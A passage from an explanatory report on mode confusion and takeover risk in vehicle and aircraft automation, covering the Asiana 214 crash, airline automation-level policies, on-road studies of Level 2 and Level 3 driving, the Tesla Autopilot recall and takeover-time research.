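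Conventional cruise control is at Level 0 in J3016, so this entire sequence takes place without the car leaving the lowest level.

An autopilot can be in too many different states for anyone to check by hand. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, used a model checker, a program that explores every state that a system described to it can reach. In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), he applied it to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. He started from a simulator flight that Everett Palmer of NASA had described in 1995.

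In that flight, the crew had set the autopilot to climb and level off at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to "altitude capture", the mode that levels the aircraft off. An instant later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Slightly earlier, this would have changed only the rate, but in altitude capture it also put the autopilot back into a climbing mode and cancelled the levelling off. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet to about 5,500.

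Rushby described the autopilot and a simple version of what a pilot would expect, which is that an autopilot set to level off at an altitude will do so unless the pilot cancels the instruction. The model checker found the sequence of events that broke this expectation. Rushby's contribution was to make the search automatic and exhaustive within the model. Designers can run it before an aircraft flies, and again to check whether a proposed repair creates a new problem.

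The method requires someone to supply the user's mental model. If real pilots think differently, the program will miss some of their surprises and report others that they would never have. It also doesn't estimate how often the problems it finds would occur.

### Asiana Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 suffered serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, in 2014.

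The captain at the controls was still training on the 777. An instructor on his first trip in that role sat beside him, and a third pilot was observing. The radio beam that marks the descent path was out of service, so the crew flew the approach by eye. They descended too slowly, and five miles from the runway the aircraft was well above the proper path.

To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. They had already set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called "hold", which leaves the throttles where they are and does not control speed. The display showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots noticed.

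At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing. The throttles were still at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Under Asiana's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing, but they continued, and the aircraft sank below the proper path. At about 200 feet they realised that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

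The mode confusion had the same structure as in the cruise-control example. The captain expected an engaged autothrottle to maintain speed, but the autothrottle had at least two engaged states, and in one of them it did not control speed.

An odd feature of the flight director, which shows pilots where to steer, made this harder to predict. Each pilot has a separate switch for it, and the captain's was off while the instructor's was on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed.

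The Safety Board named four probable causes, and only one was the captain's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control. The others were the crew's poor management of the descent, their inadequate monitoring of the airspeed, and their delay in abandoning the landing. As contributing factors, the Board listed the automation's complexity and the inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. It also listed poor cockpit coordination, the captain's lack of training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

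Without the mode confusion, the autothrottle would have added power as Flight 214 slowed, and the aircraft would probably not have crashed. But both pilots could see the airspeed, and they could have climbed away safely at 500 feet. The accident therefore resulted from both the mode confusion and the pilots' failure to watch their instruments. The two were connected, since the captain had stopped watching the speed partly because he expected the autothrottle to control it.

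### How common are mode errors in flight?

Two months after the crash, a working group advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a broad review of how pilots use automation, *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group's members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities, and included Sarter and Woods. They examined 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, 734 voluntary reports from pilots and others in the United States, and summaries of 9,155 ordinary flights that trained observers had watched from the cockpit.

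The group found that pilots still confused modes, although an FAA team had raised the problem in 1996 and manufacturers and airlines had responded with better displays and more training. It is less clear how often this confusion leads to accidents. According to the main text, 27% of the accidents involved "mode selection errors", which would be seven of the 26, but an appendix mentions only two. The group picked accidents relevant to its subject, so neither figure is a share of all air accidents. Investigators may also miss some errors, because they often cannot establish which mode a pilot meant to select.

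The observers' notes are more informative about everyday flying. The group analysed over 2,200 accounts of flights on which an observer had rated the crew's use of automation as poor to marginal or outstanding. Pilots' use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings during climb and descent. Because the sample left out unremarkable flights, this figure is not the share of all flights that had a mode problem.

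Some airlines required pilots to call out every mode change. The notes showed that crews could follow this procedure correctly and still become confused. Crews who avoided confusion had worked out in advance what each selection would make the aircraft do, and had discussed it in more detail than the rules required. Several airlines told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that they had stressed modes too much and given too little attention to the broader task of managing where the aircraft was going.

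### The ladder that airlines gave up

The group also asked airlines what they told pilots about using automation. The answers varied widely, even among airlines flying the same type of aircraft. Some let pilots use whatever automation they considered appropriate, while others required the highest level possible in the circumstances, which implies that a higher level is the better choice.

Several airlines began with explicit levels of automation, which they described as a simple hierarchy and applied rigidly. Such a scheme might put hand flying at the bottom, the autopilot following targets the pilot dials in at the middle, and the fully programmed flight management system at the top. After training pilots and flying with these definitions, several airlines concluded that the definitions assumed a linear hierarchy that "does not exist". Pilots can switch automation features on separately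 and in different combinations.

Even with only two automated features, some combinations can't be ranked by level of automation. Having the autopilot and autothrottle both off is the least automation, and having both on is the most. But a pilot can also fly by hand while the autothrottle controls the speed, as the Asiana captain thought he was doing, or let the autopilot steer while setting the engine power by hand. Neither of these is more automated than the other, because they automate different tasks.

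A ladder leaves out more combinations as the number of features grows. Four features that a pilot could switch on and off independently would allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, but a ladder that adds one feature at a time has only five rungs. On a real aircraft, some combinations are impossible and each feature may have several modes, so the true number is different, but the ladder still leaves some combinations out.

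The airlines revised their policies to let pilots use the combination of features that suited the situation, without rigidly defining it as a level. The group also doubted the common advice that confused pilots should switch off all the automation. Depending on the aircraft and the situation, it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic control of engine power on.

The group recommended replacing a policy on automation with one on managing the flight path, meaning the aircraft's course, height, speed and energy. Pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times, and automation is one of their tools for controlling it. The policy should also identify suitable times to fly by hand, so that pilots keep up the skill. It should separate guidance, which determines where the aircraft should go, from control, which moves it there. A single scale from manual to automatic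 easily obscures this distinction, because a flight director can provide guidance while the pilot flies by hand.

The group still suggested that airlines consider levels as a "communication mechanism", but warned that detailed, prescriptive levels had proved difficult to apply. It also found no single policy that would suit every airline.

In 2016, ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, noted in *Flight Path Management Philosophy, Policy, and Procedures* that some airlines had simply given crews a set of automation levels and left them to decide which to use and when. The committee asked for more specific guidance on what each tool does and when to combine it with others. It also argued that a policy concerned only with automation can lead pilots to treat the flight path as the machine's responsibility.

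The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adopts much of this as advice that is not legally binding on airlines. The pilot flying controls the aircraft with "any appropriate combination of manual or autoflight inputs", and counts as in control whether the automation is on or off. Every pilot in the crew must know the current and intended flight path and be able to fly it by hand.

Categories are still useful in aviation for other purposes. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) proposes four, from "assistive" to "autonomous", to help decide how reliable a system must be and what qualifications its pilot needs. Each category applies to a task, such as controlling speed, and the FAA avoids calling a whole aircraft autonomous. It also advises designers to reduce the number of modes and combinations that pilots have to manage.

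The airlines' experience is a reason not to give drivers a level number as their operating instructions, but it doesn't make J3016's classification wrong. The airlines' levels were instructions for pilots in flight, while J3016 classifies designs. J3016 also handles combinations better, because it puts adaptive cruise control and lane centring at the same level without ranking them, though a driver can't tell from the level alone which task remains. Whether levels work as a scientific model of how people cope with automation is a separate dispute.

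The evidence for the change of policy is also limited. It comes mainly from interviews with airlines, which are a good source on what their pilots found unworkable. But without a comparison of accidents or mode errors before and after the airlines dropped their levels, it can't establish that the change made flying safer.

### Safer aircraft and trained pilots

Despite these problems, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that commercial aviation's accident rate was the lowest it had ever been, and that automated systems had contributed significantly. These systems reduce pilots' workload for much of a normal flight and follow a planned path more precisely. The group also cited US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing power in both engines. A system that keeps the aircraft from pitching up so far that it stalls helped during that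 flight.

Pilot training, air traffic procedures and safety data improved over the same period, so the safety gains weren't all due to automation. The group attributes a large reduction in crashes into terrain partly to mandatory systems that warn pilots about the ground ahead. These systems improve safety without taking over any of the flying. The autopilot, by contrast, can make an ordinary flight easier but an emergency harder to handle. Pilots told the group of long periods with little to do, but last-minute route changes could leave them reprogramming a computer when they were busiest.

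Airline pilots also have protections that drivers lack. They train on a particular type of aircraft, pass regular checks and usually fly with a colleague who monitors them. At cruising altitude they often have time to work out what has gone wrong. A driver may buy a car with several automated features, receive no formal training in any of them and have only a few seconds to react. If trained pilots still confuse modes, there's little reason to expect a manual to prevent drivers from doing so.

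However, pilots may face a harder version of the problem. The 737-300 gave them at least five ways to change altitude, and its flight management system could carry out a long sequence of instructions that they had entered much earlier. Cars with driving automation generally have fewer modes. A driver can also see at once if the car drifts towards another lane, while a pilot who has selected the wrong descent mode may see nothing unusual through the windscreen. Cockpit error rates therefore can't replace measurements of how often drivers mistake their car's mode.

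## How often do drivers mistake which mode the car is in?

Researchers have repeatedly seen people lose track of which mode their car was in during drives of about an hour. These studies are too small to give a rate for everyday driving. They also count several different mistakes as mode confusion, some much more dangerous than others.

### Four kinds of mistake

A driver may believe that a feature is on when it is off. Suppose someone using a Level 2 feature on a freeway brakes for a merging truck, and braking switches the feature off. They speed up again with the accelerator, then brake late for the next slow vehicle because they expected the car to brake by itself.

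Drivers may also mistake Level 2 for Level 3. For example, a driver might read messages while a Level 3 feature drives through a traffic jam, take over when the jam clears, and turn on the Level 2 feature a few minutes later. The car seems to be driving itself again, so the driver goes back to reading messages, and nobody is watching for hazards the feature misses.

Drivers can easily miss a drop to a lower level if the car keeps moving in much the same way. Suppose a driver at Level 2 steers around a pothole, which cancels the automatic steering but leaves the adaptive cruise control on. The car is now at Level 1. It still keeps its speed and its distance from the car in front, but it will go straight on at the next bend unless the driver steers.

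Finally, a driver may switch a feature off by accident, for example by resting a foot on the accelerator for too long. This slip becomes mode confusion only if the driver doesn't notice that the lane symbol has disappeared from the display.

Drivers also make the opposite mistake, believing a feature is off when it is on. Novakazi and colleagues (2025) mention this in a conference paper on the misuse of automated vehicles, and Degani's cruise-control example describes the same mistake.

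### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

The most detailed recent study of a car with several levels of automation comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. The drivers' average age was 44. All commuted by car and regularly used adaptive cruise control, and none worked for a carmaker. Volvo Cars supported one of the researchers.

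The car had three modes: manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. Level 3 was simulated. When a participant engaged it, a driver hidden in the back seat took over, while a second hidden researcher controlled the messages on the display. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study.

Participants could turn on Level 2 with a button at any time, but had to keep their hands on the wheel and supervise. Level 3 was available only on certain stretches, after a prompt. They engaged it by holding down two buttons, and could then let go of the wheel and do something else. At the end of the stretch, the car issued a request to intervene. Leaving Level 3 always returned the car to manual driving, even if the driver had been using Level 2 before.

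Each drive lasted about 45 minutes, at up to 80 km/h (50 mph), and included roughly eight minutes of Level 3 in each direction. Halfway through, the researchers switched the display to a different design, so every participant used both. They filmed them, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them for half an hour afterwards.

| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
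| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to turn on Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a request to intervene | 3 | 3 |

For the second row, the paper's text attributes the 19 attempts to four drivers, but its results table gives 15. Whichever figure is right, these drivers mainly misunderstood when Level 3 was available. The car did not engage it and gave no reason, so they tried again.

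Kim and colleagues use "mode confusion" broadly, to include uncertainty about the driver's role. The last row contains the clearest cases of a mistaken belief about the mode itself. Two of those three drivers expected the car to return to Level 2 after Level 3. A driver who expects this might wait for steering assistance that the car won't provide. All three cases occurred at a driver's first request to intervene, which suggests that people quickly learn which mode follows Level 3.

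The five drivers who let go of the wheel at Level 2 are harder to classify. In two of the 11 cases, their hands hovered beside the wheel, as if they were testing the system. In the other nine, they let go completely. The drivers may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or carried over a habit from Level 3 while knowing that the mode had changed. The video doesn't show which, so anywhere from none to all five may have mistaken the level.

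Three drivers kept both hands on the wheel at Level 3. This is harmless and may reflect distrust rather than mode confusion, but one of them said they were still trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

The accidental switch-offs happened when drivers pressed the brake or the accelerator. They eventually saw on the display that Level 2 was off, but they didn't understand why, and some made the same mistake again. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

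Even if all five hands-off drivers had mistaken the level, a sample of 16 is too small to give a precise rate for drivers in general. Five out of 16 is 31%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 56%, and that assumes a random sample. The setting could also have raised or lowered the number of mistakes. The participants were new to the car, so they probably made more mistakes than owners would. But they had just heard an explanation of each mode, and a researcher was sitting beside them. They had also been told not to brake or steer while Level 3 was on, which removed two ways of leaving it by accident.

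### Knowing the job but not who is in control

An earlier study by the Chalmers group found less confusion about what the driver has to do. In *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) took 20 drivers on trips of about 90 minutes around the San Francisco Bay Area in June 2019. Hidden researchers again simulated the automation, which consisted of a Level 2 system that controlled speed and helped keep the car in its lane, and a Level 4 system that drove by itself in heavy traffic. Before setting off, the participants learned that they were responsible at Level 2 but not at Level 4.

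After the participants had spent an hour and a half in the car, the researchers asked them to describe the two systems and sorted their statements by theme. All the participants understood that Level 2 needed their constant attention and that Level 4 didn't.

They were less sure who was in control at Level 2. Some thought they were, while others described sharing control with the car, and one found it "ambiguous" how much responsibility the system would take. There were also mistakes about what the systems could do:

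- Some participants reversed the conditions, and thought that Level 2 was for congestion and Level 4 for cruising.
- Participants credited the Level 2 system with steering, though it could only correct the car's position in the lane. They described the Level 4 system as only speeding up and slowing down, though it did all the steering.
- Some believed that the Level 4 system noticed traffic lights and signs, which it couldn't.

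Novakazi and colleagues didn't count mode errors, and what people can explain may differ from what they do in traffic. For the driver, Level 2 differs more from Level 4 than from Level 3, and the researchers predicted notably more confusion in a car that combined Levels 2 and 3. The Gothenburg study tested that combination, but with a different method, so the two sets of results can't confirm the prediction.

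Novakazi and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Bobbie Seppelt and colleagues, in which people also had trouble with the levels between driver assistance and full automation, though they could tell those two apart. In another Wizard of Oz trial, which Kim and colleagues describe, the Level 2 system performed so well that participants concluded they weren't responsible for the driving. They knew which feature was on but misunderstood their own role, so a display that only named the active mode wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

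### Level 2 without a hidden driver

In a Wizard of Oz study, a skilled person may drive more smoothly than a real system would. Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, avoided this by observing 21 drivers in a partially automated vehicle in ordinary traffic on a public highway. They measured the drivers' acceptance of the technology before and after the trip, and collected ratings of engagement, workload and safety for automated and manual driving.

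The drivers felt less engaged when the automation was on, but rated workload and safety about the same in both modes. They liked the technology, and some became complacent. Many of the times drivers switched a feature off, they did so by accident, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to trouble with the physical controls. In some cases the driver then thought the car was still in automated mode, although they were responsible for the main driving tasks. The researchers blamed this partly on a lack of cues about mode changes and the current mode.

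According to Kim and colleagues, drivers often noticed the mistake from the car's speed instead of the display, which matters for anyone designing a remedy. For example, a driver expected the car to slow down and realised that the system was off when the car didn't, by which point the driver already needed to brake. The accidental switch-offs came early in the trials, which again suggests that practice helps.

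Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, also used a car with real automation, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. Their video recordings showed mode errors, complacency and too much trust in the system. Some drivers failed to engage Autopilot properly.

These road studies make it hard to dismiss the mistakes as a product of simulation. They don't give the risk on an ordinary commute, which researchers could estimate only if they knew how many mode changes drivers make and how many they misread. Small samples are especially weak evidence that a mistake is rare. If a researcher watched 300 mode changes and saw no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of observations. At that rate, someone who changed modes ten times a day would make a mistake every ten days on average. Most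 of these mistakes would presumably be harmless, but the road studies don't measure that either.

### The recall of Tesla's Autopilot

The largest set of crashes with a possible link to mode confusion comes from a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, a form of adaptive cruise control, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The car is at Level 2 when both are on and at Level 1 when only the cruise control is on.

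NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises a review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The investigators set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something ahead that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | 45% |
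| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 31% |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 | 24% |

The last group matches the pothole example. The driver turns the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stays on and maintains the car's speed as it drifts out of its lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives details of 55 of these crashes. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering, and a car at 60 mph travels 440 feet in five seconds.

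The investigators had video and data logs for many of the crashes, but the logs recorded how drivers used the steering wheel and couldn't show which mode they believed the car was in. NHTSA wrote only that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer", and identified inattention combined with the system's design as the main cause. A driver looking at a phone could drift off the road in the same way without thinking about the mode at all, so the 111 crashes can't all be counted as confirmed cases of mode confusion.

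The count could also miss some cases. The investigators excluded crashes in which Autopilot wasn't fully engaged, which would rule out crashes by drivers who wrongly thought it was on. Tesla's data also have gaps, because the company mostly learns of a crash when the airbags or similar devices go off, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record.

None of the crashes after a steering override was fatal. All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were in the group that hit something ahead, where investigators were mainly concerned about inattention.

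In NHTSA's tests, Level 2 systems from carmakers other than Tesla suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. So the same small steering correction could leave a Tesla at Level 1 and another car at Level 2.

Tesla issued a recall on December 12, 2023, covering 2,031,220 cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) warns of a higher risk of collision if drivers misuse Autosteer and, among other things, "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". The report thus acknowledges mode confusion, though Tesla added that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA's closing summary is more direct and describes the remedy as partly an attempt to reduce mode confusion.

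NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy, which was a software update. One part addressed mode confusion by letting drivers turn on cruise control and Autosteer with a single pull of the control instead of two. With this option enabled, an accidental steering override switches off both features. The car then slows noticeably, which alerts the driver to take over.

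The other four parts concerned attention and warnings. Tesla enlarged the alerts on two models and moved them higher on the screen. It also made the attention checks stricter when a driver had just engaged Autopilot or was near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly failed the checks now faced a one-week suspension.

On cars already on the road, the single-pull option was off by default, so owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again even while driving. Drivers who are prone to losing track of the mode are perhaps the least likely to look for such a setting.

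In April 2024, NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry that includes mode confusion among its subjects. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Five of them (25%) followed an accidental steering override, almost the same share as before the recall, but 20 crashes are too few to show whether the remedy worked. The share also doesn't show how often such crashes happen, and NHTSA didn't report whether those five drivers had enabled the single-pull option.

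In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference between the old and updated software in how the warnings began. The agency asked Tesla why the single-pull option wasn't the default and how many cars had it switched on each week. The concern, according to Fortune (2024), was that a driver might not quickly notice that Autopilot was off and that they had to take over.

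The inquiry appears to have no public closing report. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update by January 2026, but their owners may not have enabled the option. Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada that month, according to Electrek. Its later sales may therefore add little evidence on whether this remedy works.

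### Displays, sounds and fewer modes

The usual proposal is a clearer display. In the Gothenburg study, one design showed a large picture of hands on a steering wheel during Level 2, and the other showed only a small icon. Drivers took their hands off the wheel four times with the large picture and seven times with the icon. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that a display can reduce the problem.

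The evidence for that is weak, because only five drivers were responsible for all 11 cases. The designs differed much more in how often drivers tried to engage Level 3 where it was unavailable, with 16 attempts on the first and three on the second. The researchers attributed this difference to trial and error rather than the display, since both designs gave similar information about availability. The same caution should apply to the difference between four and seven cases.

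They cite better evidence from another 2025 study by Kim, Sina Nordhoff and others, on displays for Level 2. A permanent icon or text about keeping hands on the wheel improved drivers' understanding of that requirement, though drivers who understand it may still not follow it.

In the study by Wilson and colleagues, drivers missed an accidental switch-off even though a sound accompanied the change on the display. The drivers relied on the car's speed, which gives some support to Tesla's approach of slowing the car when the automation ends. A driver can feel this without looking at a screen. But unexpected slowing may create a hazard for the vehicle behind, so the approach needs testing in traffic.

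Training has produced more consistent results. Kim and colleagues cite three studies, from 2015 to 2020, in which trained drivers made fewer mode-related errors than untrained ones. But it is difficult to get the training to people who buy or borrow a car. Participants in both Chalmers studies received an introduction like the one buyers get at a dealership, and they still misunderstood parts of the system. The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, recommends more education along with intuitive displays, feedback through several senses and driver monitoring.

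Carmakers could also reduce the number of modes. In a 2018 experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, Anna Feldhütter, Christoph Segler and Klaus Bengler compared drives that alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 with drives that offered only Level 2. Participants made more mode errors when the levels alternated. This supports the critics' argument more directly than a count of mistakes in a single car does, because it compares one automated mode with two.

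Removing Level 2 from a car with Level 3 would leave the driver without steering help wherever Level 3 was unavailable, unless the car offered some other assistance. A smaller change would be to make the switching rules consistent, so that the car always enters the same mode when it leaves Level 3. The Gothenburg car already did this by returning to manual driving, and in a 2024 survey by Kim and others, drivers preferred that rule after a request to intervene. Two of the 16 participants nevertheless expected Level 2, so a carmaker that adopts the rule would still have to make it clear to drivers before their first takeover.

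## How risky is it to hand control back to a driver?

A driver who knows which mode the car is in can still take over badly. Someone who has been watching a film may hear the request to intervene and grab the wheel at once, without knowing why the car needs help or what is in the next lane. The risk depends on how much warning the driver gets, how closely they have been following the traffic, and what the car does if they don't respond.

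### From the alert to the manoeuvre

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h (81 mph), or about 36 metres a second, when it detects roadworks that close its lane. The takeover then has six steps:

1. The car issues a request to intervene, and the driver notices it.
2. The driver looks up from the film at the road.
3. They put their hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal.
4. They work out that the lane is ending and that a truck is alongside.
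5. They decide to slow down and merge behind the truck.
6. They carry out the manoeuvre and keep adjusting until the car is moving steadily.

The steps can overlap. Drivers can easily have their hands on the wheel before they understand what is happening, because they can reach for it without knowing anything about the traffic.

Researchers define takeover time slightly differently, but it generally runs from the request to the moment the driver starts to control the car. It covers the first three steps and perhaps only part of the fourth. A driver who steers after 1.5 seconds and hits the truck would therefore have a better takeover time than one who checks the mirror, steers after four seconds and merges behind the truck.

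*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier experiments as evidence that takeover quality also depends on what the driver was looking at and thinking about, and on how well they understand the situation. Researchers therefore also measure how sharply drivers steer and brake, and how much room they leave around an obstacle. Another common measure is time to collision, the time left before a crash if nobody changes course or speed.

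Control can stay poor for a while after the driver starts steering. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers steered more steadily when they could predict when the automation would switch off. This suggests that early warnings would help with predictable events, such as the end of a freeway.

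### How long drivers take

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of takeover time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses their data, counts 519 mean takeover times and 18 factors that influence them, including the driver's age, the type of alert, the task the driver was doing and the time available. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer if they had been using a handheld device or doing something they had to look at. They were faster in urgent situations, so a short takeover time may only mean the driver had little time to think.

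*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports that the mean takeover times from different studies averaged 2.72 seconds. Those means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers must have varied even more. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds, and warns that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

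Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers in no immediate danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the full distribution of times because a few were so long. The slowest drivers weren't necessarily struggling, since nothing forced them to hurry.

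At 130 km/h, the car would cover these distances before the driver took control:

| Takeover time | Source of the figure | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds | Shortest mean in the review | 25 metres |
| 1.9 seconds | Fastest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 69 metres |
| 2.72 seconds | Average of the means in the review | 98 metres |
| 19.79 seconds | Longest mean in the review | 715 metres |
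| 25.7 seconds | Slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's study | 928 metres |

A Level 3 system should still be driving over that distance, so a slow takeover is dangerous only if the system encounters something it can't handle or stops driving before the driver takes over. At Level 2, the same delay can leave nobody responding to the hazard.

### When no alert comes

Two examples in SAE International's J3016 show how much the warning can differ between levels. In the first, a camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature. The feature displays a message and switches off at the same moment, so the driver has to start steering immediately. In the second, a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 system. The system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for several seconds while it slows down.

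A driver at Level 2 may get no message at all. If the feature doesn't recognise a stationary truck, there is no fault to report, so the driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it isn't going to, and brake.

Level 3 has a smaller version of this problem. A suspension part may break without the system detecting it, and SAE International expects the user to notice vehicle failures they can feel.

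A Level 2 driver gets no alert but is supposed to be watching the road already. A driver who is watching begins the takeover at the fourth step, with a good idea of where the truck is. A Level 3 user gets a warning but may have to start with no idea of what is around the car. Which is safer depends heavily on whether Level 2 drivers keep watching.

The best summary of that evidence is Vasta and Biondi's 2025 meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, which covers 41 studies with 1,482 participants. They compared manual driving with Level 2 driving, in 19 studies on roads and 22 in simulators. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as texting. They excluded studies that gave people a side task only during automated driving, so the difference isn't just a result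 of researchers assigning those tasks.

They found no significant difference in mental workload, the mental effort a task requires. This only partly fits Canellas and Haga's account, in which the Level 2 driver has too little to do for most of the trip. But opposite effects may cancel out in the average. Some of the earlier studies found lower workload at Level 2 and others found no change, while Kim et al. (2023) found an increase, which they attributed to the effort of supervising the system for a long time.

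Differences in measurement explain some of this disagreement. In one standard test, drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, and slower or less accurate responses are normally taken to mean higher workload. In a 2018 study, however, Biondi and colleagues interpreted poorer responses at Level 2 as a sign of lower workload. They may have been right that drivers had disengaged, but the test alone can't distinguish a driver who is too busy to respond from one who has stopped paying attention.

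The studies of where drivers look also disagreed. Some found fewer glances at the road and more at the car's touchscreen. Gaspar and Carney (2019) found slightly longer glances at the touchscreen, but no increase in the total time looking away from the road.

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a 2014 review by De Winter, Happee and colleagues, helps explain why automatic steering matters so much here. They note that people who steer have to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds, even with adaptive cruise control on.

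In the review, people completed 112% as many tasks on a screen in the car with adaptive cruise control as they did when driving manually, and 261% as many when the car controlled both steering and speed. Their average workload ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 when the car did both. Many of the systems in the review were designed to let drivers stop monitoring, which may be one reason it found a drop in workload that Vasta and Biondi did not.

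De Winter and colleagues also found that automation could improve situation awareness when drivers were motivated or instructed to look for objects around them. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. When drivers did other tasks instead, their situation awareness was worse than in manual driving.

Neither review measured how often takeovers end in a crash. They suggest, however, that some Level 2 drivers will face a sudden failure in much the same state as a Level 3 user, but without a request to intervene. There is far less evidence about Level 3. Vasta and Biondi excluded Level 3 partly because they could find only one on-road study that compared it with manual driving.

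### What if the driver doesn't respond?

A request to intervene works only if someone responds to it. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an automation researcher at the University of Tsukuba, and Thomas Sheridan, who devised the 1978 scale with Verplank, based a critique of Level 3 on this point. Inagaki summarised the critique for a Japanese symposium in *何のための自動運転* ("What is automated driving for?") (稲垣, 2018).

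The 2016 edition of J3016 had the system switch off "an appropriate time" after the request. Inagaki and Sheridan asked what happens if the driver is asleep, doesn't understand the alert or doesn't feel able to take over. They compared four designs, listed here from worst to best in their ranking:

| Design | If the driver wants to refuse | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The system switches off almost at once | Nobody controls the car | Nobody controls the car |
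| The system switches off after a fixed time | Nobody controls the car | Nobody controls the car |
| The system switches off after a fixed time unless the driver refuses | The system brings the car to a stop | Nobody controls the car |
| The system switches off only once the driver is driving | The system brings the car to a stop | The system brings the car to a stop |

They read J3016 as describing the second design. To compare it with the fourth, let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over and *a* the benefit when they do. Let *b* be the benefit if the system stops the car instead, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. The expected value of each design is then:

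- **Switching off after a fixed time:** *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- **Switching off only once the driver is driving:** *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The second value is higher by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever some drivers fail to respond and an automatic stop is better than an uncontrolled car.

Suppose that out of 1,000 requests to take over, 950 drivers do so, 30 realise that they can't, and 20 never notice the alert. If the system switches off after a fixed time, 50 cars are left uncontrolled. Letting drivers refuse the request reduces that to 20, and keeping the system on until the driver takes over reduces it to zero.

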